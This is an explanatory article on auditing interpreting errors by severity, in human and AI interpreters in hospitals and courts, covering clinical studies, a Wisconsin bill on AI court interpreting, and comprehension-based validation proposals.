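# Severity-weighted error auditing for AI interpreters in hospitals and courtrooms

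## What interpreters do, and what it means to weight their errors

Interpreting means converting speech from one language into another as people talk, while translation, strictly, means converting written text. Hospitals need interpreters when doctor and patient share no language, and courts need them when a defendant or witness does not speak the language of the hearing. Even trained interpreters make errors, and severity-weighted error auditing is a method for judging how much those errors matter. Reviewers compare a sample of interpreted conversations with what the speakers said, grade each error by the harm it could do, and count serious errors more heavily than minor ones. Researchers developed the grading by studying human interpreters. Software now does some interpreting too, and the same grading might help hospitals and courts decide where to allow it.

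A plain count of interpreting errors treats a wrong dose the same as an omitted pleasantry. *Inaccurate Language Interpretation and Its Clinical Significance in the Medical Encounters* (Nápoles, Santoyo-Olsson and colleagues, 2015) includes both kinds of error, from recorded visits to a California clinic. In one, a doctor prescribed two extra-strength Tylenol tablets every 6 hours, and the interpreter said every 4. That raises the daily dose of acetaminophen from about 4 grams to 6, and too much acetaminophen damages the liver. In the other, an interpreter left out a doctor's remark that "Everything else looks good."

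### The interpreted exchange

In the textbook sequence for a clinic, the doctor speaks and stops, the interpreter interprets, the patient answers and stops, and the interpreter interprets the answer. According to *Beyond the ‘dyad’*, a study of how clinical consultations are changing, participants do not always keep to this sequence, and one or more voices can get lost.

In consecutive interpreting, the interpreter waits for the speaker to pause before talking. In simultaneous interpreting, the interpreter talks while the speaker is still talking, in court often through a microphone and earphones. In US federal courts, the Court Interpreters Act calls for simultaneous interpreting for the parties and consecutive interpreting for witnesses, unless a judge finds after a hearing that another arrangement would help the court work efficiently.

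The two jobs carry different risks. As Oregon Courts describe them, the interpreter who makes a litigant "present" at the hearing speaks only the foreign language, and none of that speech enters the record. The interpreter at the witness stand puts testimony into English, which enters the record as evidence, so the jury hears any mistakes and an appeal court later reads them.

In some federal courts, interpreters render questions simultaneously and answers consecutively. NAJIT's *Consecutive Interpreting at the Witness Stand* (2021), a position paper from the US association of judiciary interpreters and translators, argues against this mixture because a lawyer's sarcasm or reassurance is part of the question, and an interpreter hurrying to keep pace tends to flatten it. NAJIT's *Modes of Interpreting* recommends consecutive interpreting for police interviews, where the gaps between speakers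 make a clear transcript possible. Those gaps would also help anyone checking each rendering against its original later.

Interpreters' qualifications vary widely. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Guide to Judiciary Policy* ranks federal court interpreters in three groups. Certified interpreters have passed a federal examination. Professionally qualified interpreters have met other set standards, but Spanish interpreters cannot receive this rating because Spanish has the examination. Language-skilled interpreters need only satisfy the court that they can do the job. The guide also calls this last group "ad hoc", a term that in hospitals means an untrained relative, nurse or clerk who interprets.

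In 2015 Nápoles and colleagues wrote that untrained people were still the default interpreters in many health care settings. In their own study of 32 visits, professionals who had completed a 40-hour course and an oral and written examination interpreted 27, 22 of them over video. Four adult children of patients and a nurse interpreted the other five. Who interprets can also change from one stage of a patient's care to the next. *Cross-cultural communication in a women's health service* describes a service that arranged interpreters mainly for outpatient appointments and for consent to procedures. At other times, women tried to get by without one. An AI interpreter might therefore replace a trained professional, a patient's daughter or nobody, and a given error rate means something different in each case.

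Courts sometimes need two interpreters in a row. When nobody can interpret directly between Mixtec and English, one person interprets from Mixtec to Spanish and a second from Spanish to English. The second interpreter works only from the Spanish, and so passes on whatever the first got wrong.

### Inside an AI interpreter

An AI interpreter is software that renders speech in one language as speech or text in another without a human interpreter. It often works as a chain of models. In the classic chain, speech recognition turns the speaker's words into text, machine translation translates that text, and speech synthesis reads the result aloud. A shorter chain merges the first two steps into one model that turns speech directly into text in the other language. Other systems use a single speech-to-speech model for the whole job.

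*Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (Koudounas, Futami and colleagues, 2026) compared all three designs, mostly on sentences that people had read aloud. The best and worst designs scored within a few points of each other on translation quality. The chain is an old design, but researchers still build new versions. *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026) describes one, built partly because chained systems had done best in the previous year's competition.

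Errors can occur before the software recognises a word. A live system has to cut the audio into pieces, and a cut in the wrong place could put "every 6" in one piece and "hours" in the next. *BeaverTalk* (2025), an account of Oregon State University's competition entry, treats the segmenter, which makes these cuts, and the speech recogniser as the two sources of errors that spread to later stages.

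The recogniser can mishear. If it writes "fifty milligrams" for "fifteen", the translation step receives a clean, typed "fifty", and the sound that might have settled the matter is gone. So is the tone. *Interpretation inaccuracies in pain communication between Hmong patients and clinicians* found that Hmong patients convey how bad a pain is partly by lengthening words and raising their voices. An ordinary transcript keeps neither. (The human interpreters in that study lost a lot as well, by condensing patients' stories until the timing, place or severity of the pain dropped out.)

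An AI interpreter can recognize a speaker's words correctly and still change their meaning in translation. Lopez Vera (2026), in *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting*, imagines a patient who uses an idiom to describe chest tightness. The software translates it as "discomfort" when the patient meant "pressure", and the clinician delays further tests. Translation can also make cautious advice sound definite. Lopez Vera expects these systems to be weakest in languages with little digitized text or speech to train on, and human interpreters for those languages are often the hardest to find.

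Speech synthesis can spoil a correct translation, for example by garbling a drug name. To separate these errors from earlier ones, Koudounas and colleagues score the output twice, first on the translated text and then on a transcript of the synthetic speech. A lower second score suggests that either the synthesiser or the transcription program introduced errors.

A single speech-to-speech model has no handovers between components where errors can accumulate. It can still mishear or mistranslate, and an auditor then has fewer intermediate steps to inspect, though some of these models produce text alongside the speech. Simultaneous interpreting is harder for any design because the system must start speaking before the sentence is over, so it may commit to a translation before the speaker reaches the "not". *NaturalFlow* (2026) describes the field as mostly concerned with the resulting trade-off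 between quality and delay.

Any of these faults can be inaudible. The translation model produces a plausible sentence in the other language, and "two tablets every 4 hours" is just as plausible as "two tablets every 6 hours". The synthesiser reads either one in the same even voice. Naturalness and accuracy are separate properties. When Koudounas and colleagues measured each, their systems differed by more than 30% from best to worst on naturalness but were close on translation quality.

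Listeners can often hear when a human interpreter is having trouble. When a clinician in the California recordings gave a blood pressure of 100 over 60, the interpreter began the Spanish word for sixty, broke off and said "seiscientos diez" (six hundred ten). The professional interpreters that Nápoles and colleagues studied also asked a clarifying question in 10 to 12% of the stretches of speech that the researchers coded. In a viewpoint article with no tests of its own, Lopez Vera calls the lack of any such signal in AI output the "confidence illusion". A developer could build an AI interpreter that stops to ask, but a plain chain of recognition, translation and synthesis has no step that does so.

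### Types of error and grades of severity

Studies of human interpreters usually begin by sorting errors according to what went wrong in the wording. Five types recur:

- Omission: the interpreter leaves something out. In Jackson, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Alterations in Medical Interpretation During Routine Primary Care*, a clinician says "Okay, no change there" and asks about other problems, and the patient hears only the question.
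- Addition: the interpreter puts in something nobody said. Jackson and colleagues heard "any stomach pain?" become "Any stomach pain or problem with the chest?"
- Substitution: the interpreter replaces the speaker's words with others that mean something different. A patient tells the Nápoles team's clinic "They gave me a medicine" and the interpreter reports that they changed it.
- Editorialization: the interpreter offers a personal view. On learning that a patient had never seen an eye doctor, one interpreter in the same recordings added: "That doesn't make sense for diabetes though."
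- False fluency: the interpreter uses a wrong or non-existent word, such as "ear-o" for "oreja" (ear), the example in KFF Health News' *Trained Interpreters For Patients With Limited English Can Help Avoid Medical Mishaps*.

These categories overlap. Nápoles and colleagues coded the misread blood pressure as false fluency, but a wrong number also fits the definition of a substitution, and the Tylenol error seems to belong there. They gave a separate code to interpreters who answered for a patient instead of passing on the question, while Jackson and colleagues coded one such case as editorialization. A rendering can also mislead without containing any of the five error types. NAJIT gives the example of a witness from rural Central America who is asked whether she has children and replies "I am single." In her community that answers the question, but a word-perfect English version may make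 her look evasive.

Raters grade the severity of an error separately from its type. In a study by Nápoles and colleagues, two behavioural scientists coded the type of each error, and two physicians then graded its clinical significance on a four-level scale from insignificant to high. Omissions made up 65% of all errors, but only 6% of them received one of the top two grades. Substitutions were far less common, but 13% of them received one of those grades, while none of the 28 editorial comments did.

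The type of an error is only a weak guide to its severity, and first impressions of the wording are not much better. The omission of "Everything else looks good" was larger than it first appears, because in the same rendering the interpreter also left out the doctor's statement that the patient had no infection. "Okay, no change there" reads like filler, but Jackson and colleagues include it among their examples of clinically significant changes, presumably because "no change" was the clinical finding.

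These grades measure potential harm, meaning what a rater thinks an error could have caused. Actual harm depends on what happened afterwards, such as whether the patient took Tylenol every 4 hours and how it affected her. Courts similarly ask whether an error could have affected the decision or the fairness of the hearing.

### From a score to an audit

With errors counted and graded, the basic score is a weighted sum divided by the amount of speech:

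S = (w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + … + wₖnₖ) / U

Here n₁ is the number of errors in the lowest severity grade, w₁ is the weight for that grade, and so on up to the top grade, k. U is the amount of speech. A lower S is better.

The choice of divisor affects how error rates compare. Jackson and colleagues divided by utterances, which they defined as the units of speech handed to the interpreter, from one word to a few sentences long. Their Somali visits averaged 59 alterations each and their Cantonese visits 25, but the Somali visits also contained nearly twice as many utterances, so the rates per utterance were much closer, at 34% and 28%. Nápoles and colleagues divided their transcripts into units that could run to several paragraphs and recorded only the most serious error in each, so scores from the two studies can't be compared directly. Simultaneous interpreting has no clean handovers, so an auditor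 would probably have to divide by words or minutes.

If every weight is 1, S is the ordinary error rate. For the California recordings, that is 871 errors in 2,944 units, or about 0.30. If the two lower grades have a weight of 0 and the two upper grades a weight of 1, the same recordings score about 0.02. The choice of weights is disputed. If a critical error, the highest grade, has a weight of 25 and a trivial error a weight of 1, one critical error adds as much to S as 25 dropped pleasantries, and an interpreter can offset it by making fewer trivial errors. S also has no term for changes that help. Jackson and colleagues found some of these, such as an interpreter telling the patient where the laboratory was, and a scorer has to decide whether they count as errors.

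A score describes only the recordings in the sample, so an audit needs a plan, set in advance, for which conversations to sample, in which languages, and how many. Jackson and colleagues left out visits involving new symptoms, cancer or psychiatric illness because they wanted to see interpreting at its best. A hospital that left out the same visits by accident would get a score that overstates the quality of its interpreting.

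The audit also needs raters who know both languages and can judge the clinical or legal stakes. Ideally they do not know who or what did the interpreting, so in practice they work from transcripts, because a synthetic voice would reveal the machine. The audit also needs a threshold, which can be a ceiling on S or a pass-or-fail limit on critical errors that good performance elsewhere cannot offset. Lopez Vera calls for minimum standards and independent audits of AI interpreters but proposes no figures for either.

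Finally, failing the audit has to have a consequence, and the people running it need to decide what that is before they see the results. A hospital might withdraw the software, or bar it from consent discussions and medication instructions while still using it at the reception desk.

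## Four views on when an AI interpreter is acceptable

A hospital or court that withdraws an AI interpreter after a bad audit has to replace it, and people who work with interpreters disagree about what the replacement would be and how good it has to be. Much of the disagreement came out in Wisconsin, where legislators considered Assembly Bill 377 from the summer of 2025 until March 2026. The bill would have made English the state's official language and let courts and public agencies use "artificial intelligence or other machine-assisted translation tools" in place of an interpreter. Slator, a news outlet for the language industry, reported in *Wisconsin Bill Proposes English as State Language, and Allows AI Court Interpreting* that the bill neither defined those other tools nor specified how to judge whether one was good enough. One legislator thought the bill's definition of a state agency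 would include the University of Wisconsin's hospital.

### A qualified human for anything consequential

Eight organisations, most of them representing interpreters and translators, asked legislators to withdraw the bill and three related ones. Their joint letter, the American Translators Association's *Opposition to AI replacing human interpreters* (2025), objects on grounds of accountability as much as accuracy. Professional interpreters follow codes of ethics, and many take an oath and put their names and credentials on the record. Software does none of this, and the signatories asked who would answer for its errors. The bill did not specify who would be responsible, and Amanda Merkwae of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Wisconsin asked a committee whether it would be the developers, the vendors, the court or the state.

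The signatories shared Lopez Vera's worry about accuracy in languages with little digital text, which in Wisconsin include Hmong, Burmese and Karen. The ACLU of Wisconsin (2026) gave senators examples from Stanford's Legal Design Lab, in which AI had turned "trial" into "test" and "due date" into "date to give birth". The lab published those examples in February 2025, so they describe older software. The ACLU's list of proceedings is less dated and includes a trial that could end in prison, a hearing to end a parent's rights over a child, and a commitment to a psychiatric ward. In each of these, a person can lose something that correcting the error later may not restore.

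Sandra Hale and Ludmila Stern, scholars at the University of New South Wales, base their view on what interpreting requires. Hale, who helped write Australia's national standards for court interpreters, says in Open Forum's *Lost in translation* (2026) that an interpreter has to instantly achieve "the same effect in the listener as the original message". That takes cultural and ethical judgement as well as vocabulary. Stern expects AI to spread in subtitling and publishing, with a human in charge of the final product, but she sees "no real substitute" for a human at this stage in interpreting where accuracy really matters.

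Alongside their argument, Open Forum describes a trial in the Supreme Court of Victoria that did not involve AI. More than 200 interpreting errors were found in an Arabic-speaking witness's evidence, and the case continued only after a second interpreter had reviewed the transcripts. The Wisconsin letter describes a father in Dane County who was wrongly blamed for his son's accidental death after bad interpreting. Both cases support Hale's demand for training and proper working conditions, but neither is evidence of how software would have performed.

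In medicine, Lopez Vera objects that routine use of AI in place of qualified interpreters would make a lower standard of care normal for patients who prefer another language. This argument depends less on current error rates, and it sets aside whether AI can be better than no interpreting at all. A hospital might buy the software for nights when no interpreter is available and then have less reason to hire interpreters for the day. The National Council on Interpreting in Health Care, in comments to the US Commission on Civil Rights, describes interpreters as "conduits, health literacy guardians, and cultural brokers" (NCIHC (2025)). An audit of renderings covers only the conduit role, so an error score would miss some of what the hospital lost.

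### Compared with what people get now

Representative David Murphy, the Wisconsin bill's lead sponsor, told a committee in October 2025 that courts already pay for interpreters to appear in person and sometimes fly them in from other states. Senator André Jacque, a cosponsor, wanted to spare local governments "burdensome expenses", according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Legal Groups Warn AI Court Interpreters Could Jeopardize Rights* (2026). State law at the time let interpreters work by phone or video in some proceedings but required them in person at trials, according to another Wisconsin Public Radio report. In October, Austin (2026) reported in *Court Interpreter Shortages Leave Defendants Waiting for Justice* that fewer than 30 full-time court interpreters cover all of Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago.

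Clinics have the same problem on a larger scale. The California Health Care Foundation estimates that more than six million Californians, almost a fifth of the state's population, do not speak English "very well". Cost was the top language problem in Fierce Healthcare's *8 Requirements for AI Medical Interpreting*, a 2026 survey of 123 health care respondents. Interpreters are also hard to get at certain times. In *Caregiver and Pediatric Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence for Language Services*, families said they would use AI on evenings and weekends, or for a quick question when getting an interpreter seemed too cumbersome. One Russian-speaking caregiver wanted to use it to talk to the nurses.

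The alternative to software in these cases is often a relative, who may answer for the patient as well as make mistakes. In *TCM practitioners' perspectives on AI-assisted ad hoc interpreting in China*, a study of traditional Chinese medicine, a practitioner described asking the patient a question and getting the answer from the untrained interpreter, who had never passed the question on. If a hospital bans AI interpreters, clinicians may also turn to unapproved apps. Julie Mills of Boostlingo, which sells both AI and human interpreting, says a clinician with one question will pull out Google Translate before looking for the interpreter cart. Mills has a product to sell, but the claim is plausible. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) cites an American Medical Association survey in which 57% of US physicians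 were using AI translation or planned to within a year.

*Beyond translation*, a 2026 review, notes that patients often report feeling reassured by even imperfect AI interpreting, while clinicians worry about errors and lost nuance. Patients' reassurance is weak evidence that AI interpreting is acceptable, because a fluent but wrong rendering reassures them as much as a correct one.

Shortages also depend partly on what courts are willing to pay. Austin's report lists low pay among the reasons Cook County struggles to recruit and keep interpreters. In San Francisco, staff interpreters walked out for half a day on October 16, 2026, saying they earned far less than their federal counterparts (Solinsky Duryea, 2026, *S.F. court interpreters set to walk out today over ‘unfair labor practices’*). The associations that wrote to Wisconsin's legislators likewise blamed the courts' interpreting budget.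 They also doubted the promised savings, quoting a fiscal estimate in which the state's education department expected new costs to offset any modest reduction in spending on interpreters.

Courts could also use human interpreters by video. In *Testimony on Senate Bill 147* (Wanggaard, 2025), Senator Van Wanggaard cited the same staffing shortages and tight county budgets, but his bill would have let human interpreters work trials remotely. That bill stalled, but a related one, which makes remote interpreting the default in most civil proceedings, passed both houses. For many Wisconsin hearings, then, the realistic alternative to AI is a qualified interpreter on video. Murphy's argument therefore supports a narrower law than the one he proposed, Assembly Bill 377, which did not limit AI to hearings where no such interpreter could be found.

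### Machines for low stakes, people for high

Many health care organisations have, for now, divided the work between AI and humans. The California Health Care Foundation (2026) found providers and insurers in the state testing AI as a support for human interpreters and translators. They were trying it on low-risk written reminders and pre-visit instructions, and on live interpreting of routine administrative conversations. In the Fierce Healthcare survey, which Boostlingo co-ran, 85% of respondents would let AI interpret conversations about appointments and bills, some of them only with a human on standby. Far fewer accepted it for emergencies, inpatient care or sensitive conversations. These figures measure willingness to use AI, and 59% of the same respondents were not confident that it works correctly in real interactions.

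Boostlingo's own advice to hospitals includes assessing severity before the conversation, by asking what harm a misunderstanding could do and whether the conversation can move quickly to a human. For written translation, *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare* (2025) adds a check afterwards, in which a hospital's translators grade errors in a representative sample as critical, major or minor, perhaps monthly, and automated scores cover the time between.

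Some opponents of the Wisconsin bill could accept a version of this. In their letter, the associations agree that technology can assist human interpreters in specific contexts, and they recommend the ethical guidance of the SAFE-AI Task Force, a multi-stakeholder group, as a safeguard for any future law. Lopez Vera allows AI as a supplement when no professional is available, and thinks it may be worth cautiously exploring its use with standardized materials or in languages with plenty of training data. But they object to letting whoever pays for the interpreter decide which cases AI can handle.

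According to Wisconsin Public Radio, an amendment by Wisconsin legislators barred AI interpreting in cases where someone was accused of a "violent" crime. The ACLU read the same amendment as removing those defendants' right to a qualified interpreter, which suggests that the wording was unclear. Even on the more favorable reading, the charge is a poor proxy for the harm an interpreting error might cause. Hearings to end a parent's rights and psychiatric commitment hearings involve no violent charge, so AI could have interpreted both.

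The amended bill passed the Assembly in February 2026. Jessie Rodriguez was the only Republican to join the Democrats against it, because she doubted that AI could handle legal terms and idioms. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025) records that the bill failed in the Senate on March 23 under the resolution governing the session. The Senate's own version failed the same day, and its official history, the Wisconsin Legislature's *Senate Bill 357* (2025), lists no floor vote. A separate bill on AI in court proceedings, the Wisconsin Legislature's *Senate Bill 295* (2025), also failed that day. The American Translators Association counted the outcome as a win but warned that legislators could bring the bill back next session.

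Hospitals face a harder version of the boundary problem, because a conversation can change tiers halfway through. Suppose a patient calls to move an appointment and explains that her new tablets make her dizzy. The call began as scheduling but now includes a possible side effect. For the tiers to work, someone has to notice the change and bring in a human interpreter, but the receptionist has only the machine's translation of what the patient said.

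### Whether the listener understood

In February 2026, a Stanford group proposed judging written medical translation by AI on "patient comprehension and safety, not merely linguistic accuracy", according to Slator's *Why Medical AI Translation Validation Should be Different*. The group argues that a linguistically perfect translation can still fail a patient who doesn't understand its vocabulary. It would therefore test whether patients who have read their discharge instructions can identify what is safe to do.

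The pass mark is non-inferiority to certified human translation. Let p_H be the share of patients who understand the human version, p_AI the share who understand the machine's, and δ the largest drop that anyone is prepared to accept, fixed in advance. The machine passes if the data rule out

p_H − p_AI ≥ δ

The proposal would set especially strict thresholds where a mistake could kill, as with some medication instructions. Well-documented uses, such as Spanish interpretation, would need only continued monitoring. New applications, high-risk uses and languages with little digital text would need independent trials before any patient relied on them. A public database would register the studies so that nobody could report only the favorable ones. The Stanford group also sorts uses by stakes, but it relies on patients' answers instead of error counts.

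Six of the nine people behind the proposal also worked on the study by Anyaegbuna and colleagues, published a month later, which shows why they want patients involved. The study tested four AI models on 22 patient education documents in eight languages, without asking any patients. The models translated each document and then translated it back into English, and software scored how close the result was to the original. Every model averaged above 0.92 out of 1. The researchers acknowledge that such scores may miss an invented dose, or "take" changed to "do not take", and conclude that their data cannot justify relaxing human review of critical documents without studies of how well patients understand the translations.

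In *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent*, Hibbs, Nizam and colleagues (2026) describe a London study similar to the proposed test, again with written text. They asked 121 Bengali- or Sylheti-speaking volunteers to read a booklet about treatment for myeloma, a blood cancer. Half read a professional translation and half read one from Google Translate. Independent assessors, who did not know which was which, found 1 critical error in the professional translation and 11 in the machine translation. One of the 11 turned a description of what the medicine does into an instruction to the patient to kill as many myeloma cells as possible. The assessors passed only the professional translation.

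Only 10 of the 61 people who read the machine version and 9 of the 60 who read the professional version understood that treatment would prolong life but not cure the disease. One to two weeks later, 91 of the volunteers went through a simulated consent consultation with a doctor and a professional interpreter. Of those given a consent form only in English, 35% understood the aim of treatment, compared with 60% of those given a form in both languages. An audit of the interpreter's errors would not have detected the effect of the form.

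That is good evidence that accuracy does not guarantee understanding, but weaker evidence that errors don't matter. Few readers understood either booklet, and 85% misunderstood the translation the machine was compared with, so the machine had little room to do worse and matching that translation was a low standard. The comparison was also too imprecise to exclude a large difference in either direction, so it could hardly have met a strict non-inferiority standard. The main outcome covered a single fact, and a critical error about something else would not have affected it. The assessors defined a critical error as one that completely changes the meaning or makes the text unusable, which grades wording rather than harm. A clinician grading errors by their consequences might have found a smaller or larger gap.

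Comprehension is even harder to use as a test of interpreting, because the interpreter works in both directions. A hospital can ask a patient to repeat back how often to take the tablets, but quizzing the doctor in Lopez Vera's example would not reveal the error, because the doctor hears "discomfort" where the patient meant "pressure" and understands the English perfectly. Jurors listening to interpreted testimony are in the same position. Finding these errors requires comparing the interpretation with the original speech, which is again an error audit.

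### What divides them

Severity grades can support these decisions only if raters agree. If two physicians grade the same omission differently, a hospital's tiers and limits will depend on who did the grading. A plain error count ignores consequences, and *Comparing Large Language Models and Traditional Machine Translation Tools* reports that the usual automatic scores for written translation do too. Hardly anyone defends ignoring consequences, but someone has to decide how much weight each error gets, and a patient may not choose the same weights as a hospital's finance office.

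Murphy and Lopez Vera differ mainly over the comparator, and choosing it can settle the verdict before anyone counts an error.

Dividing the work by stakes also assumes that grave errors are rare in the low-stakes tier and that someone would find out if they were not. Setting such a policy therefore also requires calculating how many conversations an auditor would have to check to find a grave error, and how many patients such errors would affect before then. Nearly everyone offers human checking as a safeguard in some form, from Stern's human in charge of the final product to Boostlingo's handover to a live interpreter. Hale's warning applies to all these forms: "If you’re not trained, you may not even realise when something is wrong."

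## How hospital studies grade interpreting errors

The best evidence on whether raters agree about severity comes from studies that recorded interpreted conversations in hospitals and clinics and judged which errors could have affected the patient. The share of such errors ranges from 7% to 78% across studies. Some of that spread comes from differences in the interpreters and conversations, but a good deal of it comes from differences in how the studies graded errors.

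### The studies and their scales

Much of the later work builds on a study by Flores, Laws and colleagues (2003), *Errors in medical interpretation and their potential clinical consequences in pediatric encounters*. Over seven months, they taped 13 visits to a hospital's pediatric outpatient clinic that were interpreted between Spanish and English. They found 396 errors, about 30 per visit. They graded each error only on whether it had a potential clinical consequence, and judged that 63% did, about 250 errors.

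A yes-or-no scale counts a fatal dosing error the same as a muddled appointment. In 2007 Gany and colleagues used five grades: clinically insignificant, mildly significant, moderately significant, highly significant and "potentially life threatening". They graded scripted visits, so every interpreting method was tested on the same material, whereas in real recordings one interpreter may get a discussion of insulin and another a discussion of sunscreen. California Healthline reported 12 times fewer medical errors with simultaneous interpreting than with other methods, and Gany's team thought this was partly because a simultaneous interpreter doesn't have to recall what was said. But whoever writes the script decides how many doses and allergies it contains, so a hospital can't use the error rate from scripted visits to predict the rate in its own clinics.

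Pham and colleagues analysed 10 family conferences from intensive care units in two Washington State hospitals, according to Pallimed's *Alterations of content of family meetings by medical interpreters* (2008). They chose the conferences from a larger set of recordings in which end-of-life decisions were likely to come up. The interpreters held a state certification. According to Kleinpell's *How Effective is Communication in the ICU* (2008), they altered 322 of 583 passages, or 55%. Most alterations changed the description of the patient's disease or prognosis. In some passages the interpreter failed to convey the medical team's recommendations or what the family wanted for the patient. Pham's team judged 78% of the alterations potentially significant. Of those, 93% worked against the goals of the conference and 7% helped.

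Jackson and colleagues worked at the same medical center as Pham's team, but their 2011 study covered only routine primary care. They recorded 16 interpreters, all with at least five years on the staff, in 38 usable visits across five languages. The interpreters altered 31% of utterances. Two internists on the research team judged that 5% of utterances contained a clinically significant alteration, and that about a fifth of these alterations were helpful.

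In one harmful example from Jackson's team, a patient reported itching and something "gooey" in the eye, but the physician heard that the patient's eyes were a little itchy, blurry and "distressed". The interpretation omitted the discharge and added blurred vision, which could lead a doctor to a different diagnosis. In a helpful example, a physician recommended a second cataract operation. The interpreter passed this on, then told the physician in English that the problem was funding and that a social worker had been suggested. Jackson's team counted this addition as a benefit, though a rater who considered only fidelity would count it as an error.

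Flores later studied a larger sample of 57 visits to the two largest pediatric emergency departments in Massachusetts. Professional interpreters handled 20 of the visits, ad hoc interpreters handled 27, and the other 10 had no interpreter. Flores explained in Physician's Weekly that his team counted 1,884 errors and judged that 18% had potential clinical consequences. These included giving a dose in tablespoons instead of teaspoons, which triples it. The share of errors with potential consequences was 12% for professionals, 22% for ad hoc interpreters and 20% where there was no interpreter. Among professionals, it was 2% for those with at least 100 hours of training and 12% for the rest.

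Nápoles and colleagues recorded 32 visits in California in 2005 but did not publish their study until 2015. They used Gany's scale without its top grade because they saw no error they considered potentially life threatening. The visits averaged 27 errors each, and 7.1% of the errors received one of the two highest remaining grades.

In Tehran, Labaf, Shahvaraninasab and colleagues (2019) recorded 20 emergency patients who spoke Azeri but not Persian, each with a family member interpreting, for *The Effect of Language Barrier and Non-professional Interpreters*. A researcher who knew no Azeri took the history, and two Azeri-speaking physicians then listened to the recordings, counted errors and marked the ones that could affect diagnosis or treatment. Labaf's team writes that about half the errors were important, but their published counts give about 35% (22 of 61 for one physician and 23 of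 66 for the other).

Expressing every result as a share of errors makes the studies easier to compare. (Gany's scripted study is missing because its headline result is a ratio between methods.)

| Study | Conversations | Question put to the raters | Share of errors graded consequential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flores and colleagues, 2003 | 13 pediatric clinic visits | Potential clinical consequence? | 63% |
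| Pham and colleagues, 2008 | 10 intensive care family conferences | Potentially significant for the goals of the conference? | 78% |
| Jackson and colleagues, 2011 | 38 routine primary care visits | Potential effect on clinical outcomes? | about 16% |
| Flores, 2012 | 57 pediatric emergency visits | Potential clinical consequence? | 18% |
| Nápoles and colleagues, 2015 | 32 primary care visits | Which of four grades? | 7% in the top two |
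| Labaf and colleagues, 2019 | 20 emergency interviews | Significant effect on diagnosis or treatment? | about 35% |

### Where raters draw the line

The two Flores studies in the table share a lead author, a patient group, a language and a yes-or-no question, and they found similar numbers of errors per visit, about 30 and 33. Yet the share of errors with potential consequences fell from 63% in 2003 to 18% in 2012. A different mix of ad hoc interpreters, which is how Labaf and colleagues explained a gap between Flores's results, can't account for the whole drop. In 2003 even the better group, the hospital's own interpreters, had 53% of their errors graded consequential, compared with 22% for ad hoc interpreters in 2012. The change from outpatient to emergency visits doesn't explain the drop either, because emergency visits are hardly less dangerous. The most likely remaining explanation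 is that the raters in the later study wanted more evidence of danger before they said yes, though differences in what the families and doctors talked about could also have contributed.

The California data show how much such a shift can do. Nápoles and colleagues scored their grades from 1 to 4 and report an average of 1.67. Since only 7.1% of errors scored 3 or 4, that average fixes most of the rest. If nearly all of the 7.1% scored 3, the share that scored 2, "mildly clinically significant", must be

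1.67 − 1 − (2 × 0.071) ≈ 0.53

and about 40% scored 1. Counting the mild errors as consequential would therefore raise the California figure from 7% to about 60%, close to the 63% that Flores found in 2003. The interpreters' work would be exactly the same. Nobody can tell from this where the 2003 raters put their line, but moving it by one grade is enough to account for nearly the entire difference between the two studies.

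The physicians gave the highest grade, a 4, to no more than about four of the 871 errors, according to an estimate from the same published figures. The standard deviation of the scores is 0.61, which is only possible if almost none of them were 4s. The Tylenol error was one of the few. A study of 32 visits can provide useful information about moderate errors, but very little about the most serious ones.

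Even the top grade is partly a matter of opinion. Nápoles and colleagues dropped "potentially life threatening" because they saw no errors that deserved it. Another pair of physicians could have given that grade to the error involving 6 grams of acetaminophen a day, and the same recording would then have failed a limit on critical errors.

Pham's 78% is based on a different idea of consequence. A family conference in intensive care is supposed to inform relatives, support them through the decision and find out what the patient would have wanted. An interpreter who softens a prognosis or leaves out a question undermines those aims, even without changing a dose or a diagnosis. Kleinpell reports that in this setting 83% of editorial comments added to clinicians' speech were potentially significant, as were 85% of omissions from clinicians' speech and 95% of omissions from relatives' speech.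 In the California clinic, editorial comments never reached the top two grades and omissions rarely did. A fixed penalty for each error type would therefore be wrong in at least one of these settings, and probably both.

### Errors per visit, per word or per error

Studies also differ in what they divide by, and the choice can change which interpreters look safer. The 2003 study is often cited for its comparison of 53% with 77%, which sounds like a clear win for the hospital's interpreters over ad hoc ones. Those percentages are shares of each group's errors, though, and the hospital's interpreters had more errors to begin with. Dividing the consequential errors per visit by the consequential share gives the total:

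hospital interpreters: 20.5 / 0.53 ≈ 39 errors per visit

ad hoc interpreters: 18.1 / 0.77 ≈ 24 errors per visit

| | Hospital interpreters | Ad hoc interpreters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consequential share of errors | 53% | 77% |
| All errors per visit | about 39 | about 24 |
| Consequential errors per visit | 20.5 | 18.1 |
| Consequential errors per 1,000 words | about 5.2 | about 5.0 |

The number of consequential errors per visit was therefore slightly higher with hospital interpreters than with ad hoc ones, though adjusting for the length of the conversation almost removes the difference. Thirteen visits are too few to conclude that ad hoc interpreters are as good. But the study shows only that a smaller share of the errors was consequential in visits with hospital interpreters, not that patients in those visits were exposed to fewer consequential errors.

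The error totals include mistakes by clinicians who tried to speak the family's language themselves. *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes* (2023), a literature review, describes one study in which clinicians' false fluency was a particular problem in visits with a hospital interpreter. In 58% of those cases the interpreter was out of the room or on the telephone, and in the other 42% the interpreter did not correct the clinician. Counting these mistakes can make a hospital interpreter's record look worse. The 2012 study includes "interpreter errors" from 10 visits that had no interpreter, so it too must have counted other people's mistakes. An auditor comparing software with people would need to record who made each error, as well as who was supposed to be interpreting.

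In a California study, Nápoles and colleagues report that 3% of errors by professional interpreters in the room were moderately or highly significant, against 7% for professionals on video and 8% for ad hoc interpreters. These percentages understate the difference between professional and ad hoc interpreters, because ad hoc interpreters also made more errors, about 64 per visit compared with 26 for professionals in the room and 19 for those on video. That is roughly 0.8 serious errors per visit with a professional in the room, 1.3 with one on video and 5.1 with an ad hoc interpreter, which puts video much closer to having a professional in the room than to using an ad hoc interpreter.

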